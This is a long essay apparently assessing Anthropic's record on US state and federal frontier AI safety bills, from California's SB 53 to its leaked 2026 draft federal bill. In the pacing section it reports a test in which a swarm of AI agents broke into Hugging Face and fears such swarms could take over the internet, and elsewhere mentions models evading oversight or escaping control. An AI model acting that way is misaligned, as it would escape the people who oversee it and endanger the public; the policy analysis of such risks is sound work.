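The full duties apply to developers above both the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue line. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a confidential summary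 of the risks from models they use internally. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The highest fine is $1 million.

Developers above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. They must report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law covered five companies when it passed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

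The bill had been considerably stronger in July. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained that independent auditors would check from 2030 whether large developers kept their safety promises. In the final weeks, legislators cut the audits, lowered the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers would now have to report the theft of a model only if someone was hurt or killed. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe to 50 victims, from 100 in an earlier text.

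Amodei maintains that Anthropic wanted more than this. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he said that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor". In the December post, he added that Anthropic had worked on an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. He did not name the company, though Google would fit because it took no public position.

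Other people's accounts support part of this. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed Anthropic as a supporter. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had provided technical assistance, while Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that the industry had asked for at least one change, which let companies disclose less detailed information. Amodei's August 2024 letter to Newsom is also evidence in his favour. In it, he warned that a law requiring only openness would let companies declare very weak precautions and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

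Other facts fit less well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last cuts, and had not publicly endorsed the stronger text. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Some of the cuts, most obviously the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, match what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, though that does not show that it asked again. Nobody has claimed responsibility for the individual edits. Wiener said days after the vote that he could not recall many of the details, and when the San Francisco Public Press asked his staff who had been involved, they said they were "unable to answer these questions".

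So other companies, not Anthropic, probably held SB 53 back. But the only evidence that Anthropic fought for the audits, or for anything else in particular, is Amodei's word. He didn't attach the stronger draft to either of his statements, and publishing it would quickly settle the matter.

The law requires a company to write and publish its own safety plan, be honest about it, and report incidents within 15 days. These requirements cost developers little, and they are nearly what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in 2024. The law omits liability, which Anthropic had described as the core of its proposal and which could have cost developers a great deal. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that Wiener advertised the lack of liability when he announced the new bill.

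OpenAI told Newsom that the state should treat any company that complies with a federal or international framework as complying with state law. Meta launched a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections) to resist regulation. Trade groups whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposed the bill. Anthropic was the only large developer to support it publicly. Amodei describes this as politically perilous at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular.

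### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 was final. The original RAISE Act was tougher than SB 53. It set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, required developers to report a stolen or escaping model even if nobody had been hurt, and let state officials read most of what a company blacked out of its published safety plan. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on threats to human survival, told the San Francisco Public Press that the New York bill closed a loophole on stolen models that California had left open.

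Anthropic's response to the bill suggests that the company does not always push for more regulation. Jack Clark, the co-founder who speaks for it on policy, said publicly that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He said that some definitions were unclear, that the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and that a company might have no chance to correct a defective safety plan before the state enforced the law. He also warned that the state could impose "multi-million dollar fines" for minor technical violations, and called this a real risk to smaller companies. He said that state bills should focus narrowly on transparency, and that ideally the whole country would have a single rule.

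Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. The act applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs, courts reserve the highest fines for severe violations, and financial firms already report cyberattacks within 72 hours. He thought that guaranteeing companies a chance to correct violations before being penalized would make the law ineffective.

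Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. A firm that can spend $100 million on a training run is not small in any relevant sense, and Clark's remark repeated the most popular argument of the industry lobbyists who wanted no law at all. The point about deadlines was at least consistent with what Anthropic had said about SB 1047 a year earlier. But this is one of Anthropic's worst results on the test of how a company reacts to a stricter proposal. It was responding to a bill with larger fines and fuller reporting than SB 53, and its spokesman publicly argued for less.

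Groups that wanted no such law went further. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source AI developers, told the leaders of both chambers that the act would undermine New York's role as a major AI hub. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement in the original bill was removed after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. The Springfield Business Journal says that a single audit survived, but the law firms that have compared the statutes treat Illinois as the first state to require an audit. OpenAI says it worked with New York's lawmakers on the law. Clark's complaints are public, but there is no evidence that Anthropic asked for the specific cuts that Hochul obtained.

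### Illinois, where Anthropic and OpenAI parted ways and then agreed

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, a bill to shield AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. Munis (2026) explained in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that a developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even if its model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, the developer would need to have published a safety plan and not to have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, saying the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

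Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

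SB 3444 is a clear example of a law that shields the firm that asks for it, and it would have shielded Anthropic as much as OpenAI. If Anthropic had wanted only its own advantage, it could have kept quiet and let its competitor take the criticism. Its opposition is also consistent with its letter of July 2024, which accepted liability for catastrophes in exchange for more freedom before any harm occurred. But the opposition is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives if the company gave up little, and it may not have given up much. The experts Munis interviewed thought the bill unlikely to pass, and attacking it was good publicity for Anthropic and bad publicity for OpenAI.

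Illinois did pass SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. Unlike those laws, SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Daily Herald.

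This time Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for the bill, as did Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project. According to CNHI, Wisor testified that three leading developers had found in their own tests that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress objected to the audits, mainly because there were no agreed standards to audit against. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

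Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in creating what he calls the strongest such law in the country. Safety experts who spoke to WIRED for *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* agreed about its strength. Anthropic's share of the credit is harder to measure. OpenAI, another leading developer, supported the same bill as part of what it calls "reverse federalism", a plan to build a national standard out of near-identical state laws, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes. Almost every legislator also voted for the bill, so it did not need Anthropic's support to pass.

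The audit is also limited. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published framework, but does not judge the framework's quality or test the model. The NYU Stern Center points out that several developers fill their frameworks with phrases like "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can audit. The law therefore exposes companies with precise commitments to more risk than companies with vague ones. Still, Anthropic supported mandatory audits in 2026 after worrying about them in 2024. The change is smaller than it looks, because the Illinois auditors do not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

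### Massachusetts and the other states

According to Amodei, the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He does not name the bills or say whether any of them passed.

Massachusetts offers the best support for him. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported on a state Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. These evaluations would be three times as frequent as those in Illinois and more demanding, because the evaluators would assess the risks themselves and not only whether the company had followed its own plan. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal.

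If Anthropic keeps supporting that proposal until a vote, it will be the clearest case of the company asking a state for something that would intrude on its own work. Evaluators who find a serious danger in a new model can embarrass Anthropic as easily as OpenAI. Amodei's claim is too general to test for Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, because a bill can be stronger than SB 53 in one respect, such as child safety, and weaker in all the others.

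### What the laws cost Anthropic and smaller firms

| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google and Meta | Safety groups | Who has the full duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Refused support in July, leaned in favour in August | Opposed | Encode and CAIS's political arm sponsored it | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
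| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed after the final cuts | OpenAI wanted other frameworks to count; Google silent; Meta funded opposition to regulation | Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (New York, as first passed in 2025) | Criticised | OpenAI says it worked with lawmakers on the law | Future of Life Institute's researcher preferred its incident reporting to California's | Companies spending over $100 million on final training runs | $30 million for repeats |
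| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | OpenAI supported; trade groups opposed | Secure AI Project testified in favour | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic tended to support bills more strongly when their fines were smaller. The two laws it endorsed without reservation have the lowest fines, and a company with annual revenue of $33.2 billion takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The pattern could be a coincidence, since the political climate and the contents of the bills also changed between 2024 and 2026, but it is what a critic who expects a self-serving company would predict.

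SB 53 also required little change to Anthropic's daily work. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, quoted the company as saying that it "actually already does" the testing and disclosure the bill required. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise presented the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law and so creating a level playing field. Like the London weavers, who got their own cloth made the standard, Anthropic stood to have its own practices made law, although OpenAI and Google also published safety frameworks and could have claimed that they already did what the bill required.

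Anthropic also argued that the bill would stop rivals from dropping their safety commitments to gain an edge, eWeek reported. But SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the promises to pause from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The law lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defends both the separate framework and the February change as necessary for flexibility. A developer can break the law's central duty only by breaking its own framework, so a company reduces its legal risk by promising less in that document.

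Amodei says some parts of the government treat Anthropic with hostility partly because of its work on state laws. That is plausible for 2025, when Anthropic was the only large developer to endorse SB 53, but less so for Illinois in 2026, when OpenAI took the same position.

The thresholds in these laws left smaller firms with light duties or none. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold late in the process, which exempted the firms for which the full duties would have been heaviest relative to their income. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later, when most of its young competitors were already exempt from the full duties, which makes it less likely that it wanted the bill to hold them back.

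## What has Anthropic publicly asked of Congress?

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI safety, so none of Anthropic's requests have taken effect. But the rules the company requests have become much stricter. In mid-2025 it wanted Congress to make large developers publish their safety practices. By November 2026 Amodei wanted a law that would let the government stop a company from training a model.

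### The moratorium and the transparency framework

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety law to replace them. Amodei argued against this moratorium in a New York Times opinion article on 5 June, saying ten years was far too long for a technology that changes so quickly. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

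Anthropic cannot claim much credit for the result, given the wide margin. But the moratorium would have freed the company from state laws and required nothing in return, and a firm that cared only about limiting its own obligations would have welcomed it or kept quiet.

Amodei's article also made a counter-offer, a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws once Congress adopted it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described a firmer position in an October 2026 statement, reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state law on AI safety only if it passed "a very strong federal standard". The standard Amodei proposed, a duty to publish documents, is not very strong. If Congress had taken the 2025 offer, Illinois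 might have been unable to require audits a year later.

In July 2025, Anthropic published a detailed transparency framework for companies with annual revenue above roughly $100 million, or research and capital spending above roughly $1 billion. These companies would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of the tests on each new model, and to be truthful about both. The framework would have required almost nothing new of Anthropic, which noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar plans.

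In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why he had asked for so little. He gave the same reason Anthropic had given over SB 1047, that the science was too young for detailed rules. Disclosure, he argued, would produce the evidence for a better law later. In January 2026, he was still calling transparency legislation the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

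In the June essay, Amodei also counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped pass. That is hard to reconcile with Jack Clark's public complaints about the bill in 2025, unless Amodei means the milder version that Hochul signed.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, seeking to attach it to the annual defence bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the December 2026 post that 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei says Anthropic worked hard to fight each attempt at preemption, mostly in private. Outsiders can check little of that work, but his public statements are consistent with his account.

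### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic asked for more than transparency rules on 10 June 2026, when it published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay. Amodei wrote that AI had become comparable to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if made badly. He wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. He attributed the change mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he wrote, showed that frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

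Others were making federal proposals at the same time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June and that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill. Amodei says that nobody pressed Anthropic to act and that it was the first large AI company to support tests and audits that could block a release. The Framework was probably not a reply to the White House or OpenAI, since Anthropic could hardly have written it in nine days. Still, Amodei noted in his essay that policymakers were becoming more open to action, and the request carried less political risk than it would have a year earlier.

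The Framework would apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a heavily funded laboratory that has no sales yet, which has only light duties under California's revenue test. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and an ordinary research budget would have no duties under the Framework.

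Covered companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and, every six months, an assessment of the risk that remains after their precautions. Once a year they would certify to a government agency that they had followed their framework.

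Most of this was already Anthropic's practice or California's law, but the penalties would be new. Anthropic (2026) proposed fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. It named no rate, but even 1% of $33.2 billion in revenue would be $332 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

The Framework's incident reporting rules are stricter than California's on model theft but looser on deadlines. A developer would have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. But it would always have 15 days to report an incident, while California allows only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California to leave contractors' staff out of its whistleblower protections, but the Framework would include them.

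The proposal goes well beyond the Illinois audit in its provisions on *independent evaluators*, outside bodies that test a developer's models and safety practices. Each developer would have to bring in at least one evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models, question staff and publish its view of the danger, including any disagreement with the developer. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets, but the developer could not stop it from publishing criticism. When Anthropic proposed this, it had not yet given any outside body comparable access on a permanent basis, so the law would have changed Anthropic's conduct as well as its competitors'.

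The weak point is that the developer chooses the evaluator, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that legislators consider having the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random.

### Who could block a model, and what the states would keep

In his June essay, Amodei insists that the government should be able to keep an unsafe model off the market. The Framework published with it is less definite, offering "a range of options" to "block or deter" dangerous releases and adding that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach. A law that only imposed fines might therefore satisfy the Framework.

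In the fullest option, a federal agency would review what developers and evaluators had published. It could act if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to limit the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy.

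One of those limits would stop the agency from acting on its own opinion of a model's danger. Suppose Congress adopted what Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", and officials believed that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, but a qualified evaluator with full access had judged the risk to be small. The agency would have to wait for the evaluator to change its mind or for some other violation. This would protect developers from political favouritism, but it would also stop officials from acting when they were right about the danger.

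The Framework is stricter on preemption than Amodei's 2025 offer. In it, Anthropic asks Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposed. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) noted that Trump, by contrast, had asked Congress for a law to supersede state AI rules.

Even a strong federal law would override the states only on specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. States would keep the rest of AI policy, and a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had obeyed the federal rules. On the subjects Congress did take over, however, states could not set stricter rules. Massachusetts, for instance, probably could not have required evaluations every four months if Congress had chosen a slower schedule. Whether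 that is a good trade depends on how much of the Framework the federal law keeps, especially whether it includes the power to block a model, which Anthropic had left open.

### Pacing

Three months later Amodei asked for slower progress, which none of his earlier proposals had included. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defined *pacing* as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Companies would continue training models, but more slowly.

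Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that an extra year or two would be valuable.

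His plan had three steps. First, each company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes have inside large banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of everyone else. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

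Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf himself agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. His objection applies mainly to the second step, in which companies would help to write the limits on their own work. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for a leading company to accept, and it is also the kind of arrangement such a company would want.

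### The five elements

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then, Politico had published the draft bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices, and voters had given Democrats control of both houses from January. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also covered the draft.

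The first element is a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or begins to use one internally. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive information with evaluators or regulators. SB 53 already requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but an assessment at the start of training would come earlier, before the company has spent most of the money. It would also legally bind Anthropic in an area where Nathan Calvin had complained that its compliance framework committed it to nothing.

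Mandatory testing and auditing come next, by government agencies or private bodies they license. The government could block a commercial release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This is much stronger than the June Framework, where blocking was optional and covered only models a company had released or wanted to release. A developer can keep a dangerous model for its own use, so a power to block only releases would not address much of what worries Amodei about self-improvement.

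He wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid what he calls "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has been subject to such a call itself. On 12 June, two days after it published the Framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In his December post, Amodei argued that a process can also make regulation stricter. He wrote that an agency that can block whatever it likes never has to be rigorous and may approve models too easily, while one that has to justify its decisions to a court will do careful work. He gave no example of such an agency. The argument is plausible, but a defined process would also protect Anthropic from another order like the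 one in June.

The third element would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's evaluators have already started work, so it is asking Congress to make its own practice the standard, and its competitors would have to catch up. But a law would also bind Anthropic, which can currently end the arrangement whenever it likes, much as it did in February with its promise to pause.

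The fourth is Amodei's "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one for some time after finishing it. The fifth is a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. In December he described this as pacing based on safety, with the government holding back models that do not meet a safety standard. How much it would slow Anthropic depends on how strict a regulator makes that standard.

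He also changed his position on state laws. In June he had been willing to let a strong federal law override the states on testing and evaluators. He later wrote that a federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The words "primarily" and "most" still allow some preemption. As in the Framework, a company that obeyed the proposed law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

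### Sixty days in law, fourteen at Anthropic

Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

If a company finished a stronger model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days a year. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so the company's researchers would almost always be working with the previous model. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), so going without the best model for most of the year could slow a company's progress considerably.

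The Straits Times took the shorter period as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei called it an experiment that might grow longer. A company can reasonably do less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With gaps that small, a voluntary wait of 90 days could erase most of Anthropic's lead, whereas a legal wait would hold back its competitors too. But a company that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little would also choose a short trial and recommend a law with a longer wait. Anthropic can settle which explanation is right by supporting a bill that contains the longer period.

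Besides the waiting period, Anthropic that month put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. They may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a reputation for caution was worth having.

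### Reception and the December promise

Amodei's timing in Congress was good. Stanton quoted a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying that AI would be a top priority for the new majority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto anything Congress passed, and doubted that enough Republicans would vote to override him. If Cohen is right, Anthropic can support a very strict federal bill for the next two years with little risk of having to obey it. Its position on state bills, which governors may sign, will be more informative during that time.

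*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" and described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. People who want more regulation were divided. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about preemption and liability, and agreed that fear of China did not justify skipping reasonable precautions. But he thought the safety standard that Anthropic holds up for others to match was "still woefully inadequate", and that racing to set it might therefore not be worthwhile. More than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut had wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, a much stronger measure than a 90-day delay.

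Amodei partly answered Karpf in the November essay. He wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that defects can endanger the public even if all the others behave well.

In the December post, he promised that Anthropic would support all five elements, with federal preemption mainly as a floor. He said he would be personally involved in the coming months, in the states and in Washington, and that the company would back bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills matched these ideas. He did not promise a new bill, and thought an informal framework that members of Congress could use in their own bills might work better. He also warned that Anthropic and safety advocates would sometimes disagree about the details, and asked the advocates not to attribute every disagreement to the company's interests.

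The promise is specific enough to check, at least on the waiting period and the states. Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had advocated the same things in every setting as in its published proposals. In the same post, he conceded that the leaked draft was too broad on preemption.

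## What was in the bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices?

Anthropic's draft bill would have turned much of its Advanced AI Framework into federal law. It would have had outside evaluators examine frontier models, let the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a dangerous one, and overridden several state safety laws. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

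In the October statement that Mowshowitz reprinted, Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had been promoting the Framework for months and some policymakers wanted to know what it would look like as a bill. Cimino said Anthropic then wrote one and gave it to a small number of congressional offices that were already working on AI safety. Companies often draft text for lawmakers, and doing so is not improper in itself, but it gives a company more influence than a policy paper would because staffers can copy clauses straight into a real bill.

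Anthropic's description of the draft changed within three days. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) reported that a spokesperson first told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the Framework and that Congress should act on them. By 19 October safety advocates had attacked the text, and Anthropic "found itself on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Cimino was by then saying that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted and that the company would rewrite the part on preemption to match the Framework better. So the spokesperson's description was wrong at least about preemption.

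### The bills Congress already had

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That bill began as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the two published on 4 June with four colleagues from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework had to cover the security of unpublished models, serious incidents and the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model evades oversight. A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost a company with annual revenue of $33.2 billion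 about 1.1% of that revenue.

The June draft also included independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* noted. In return, Congress would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

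Safety groups disliked this trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a generational mistake. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but judged that its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

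Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER itself in July. By September, senators were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it combined a duty of care for AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others) with a power to block unsafe models, and that it would also have overridden state laws. OpenAI was lobbying too, and emailed a number of congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

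Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic was still offering its draft as a template in September. By then Congress already had proposals for outside evaluation and the power to block models. The draft could strengthen or weaken those proposals, but Anthropic could not claim that Congress had nothing else to work with.

### Evaluators who certify themselves

Under the draft, an independent evaluator would periodically examine each developer and its models. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim points out that the draft set no standards for them and required no licence, so they could certify themselves. FRONTIER has both standards and licensing.

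*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the developer could pay the evaluator, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. This rule bars a bonus for a clean report, but a developer could still pay the agreed fee for a critical report and hire somebody else the following year. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

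Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and most people accept this. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress set up a board that registers the auditors of listed companies, writes their standards, inspects their work and can bar them from the business. Anthropic's draft would have required AI evaluators to do little more than register. They would have had no licence to lose, so their main reason to be strict would have been their reputation.

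An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours. Anthropic had objected to 72-hour deadlines twice before, in California and New York, but those applied to developers reporting safety incidents. The duty is useful because the government would hear an outsider's warning directly, but it depends on the evaluator concluding that the risk is imminent, which a lenient evaluator would do less often.

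These clauses were weaker than Anthropic's Framework, which suggested that the government might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and listed evaluator licensing as a subject for federal law. Cimino promised to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, which might let California or Illinois do what the draft did not allow Commerce to do.

Compromise does not explain very well why the bill has no licensing requirement. A company may leave something it wants out of a private draft because legislators would never accept it, and Cimino says this text was never meant to contain everything. But at least one important member of the Republican majority, Obernolte, had already put licensing in his own bill.

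### What Commerce would have to prove

The government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government could not block a model that threatened to cause $900 million in damage through a cyberattack with no casualties. It also could not block a model for helping criminals commit $5 billion of ordinary fraud, because fraud was not one of the listed causes.

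Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law. The numbers do match those in SB 53. But SB 53 uses them to define the dangers a company must assess and write about, and the June discussion draft used them in much the same way. Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could intervene. Setting a threshold too high is a more serious mistake in that kind of law than in a disclosure law, because people could keep using a dangerous model instead of just getting a less complete report.

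The word "imminent" may restrict the power even more than the numbers do. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of helping somebody kill a million people within the next three years. That is 20,000 deaths on average, or 400 times the threshold. A judge could still reasonably decide that a 2% chance spread over three years is not an imminent threat.

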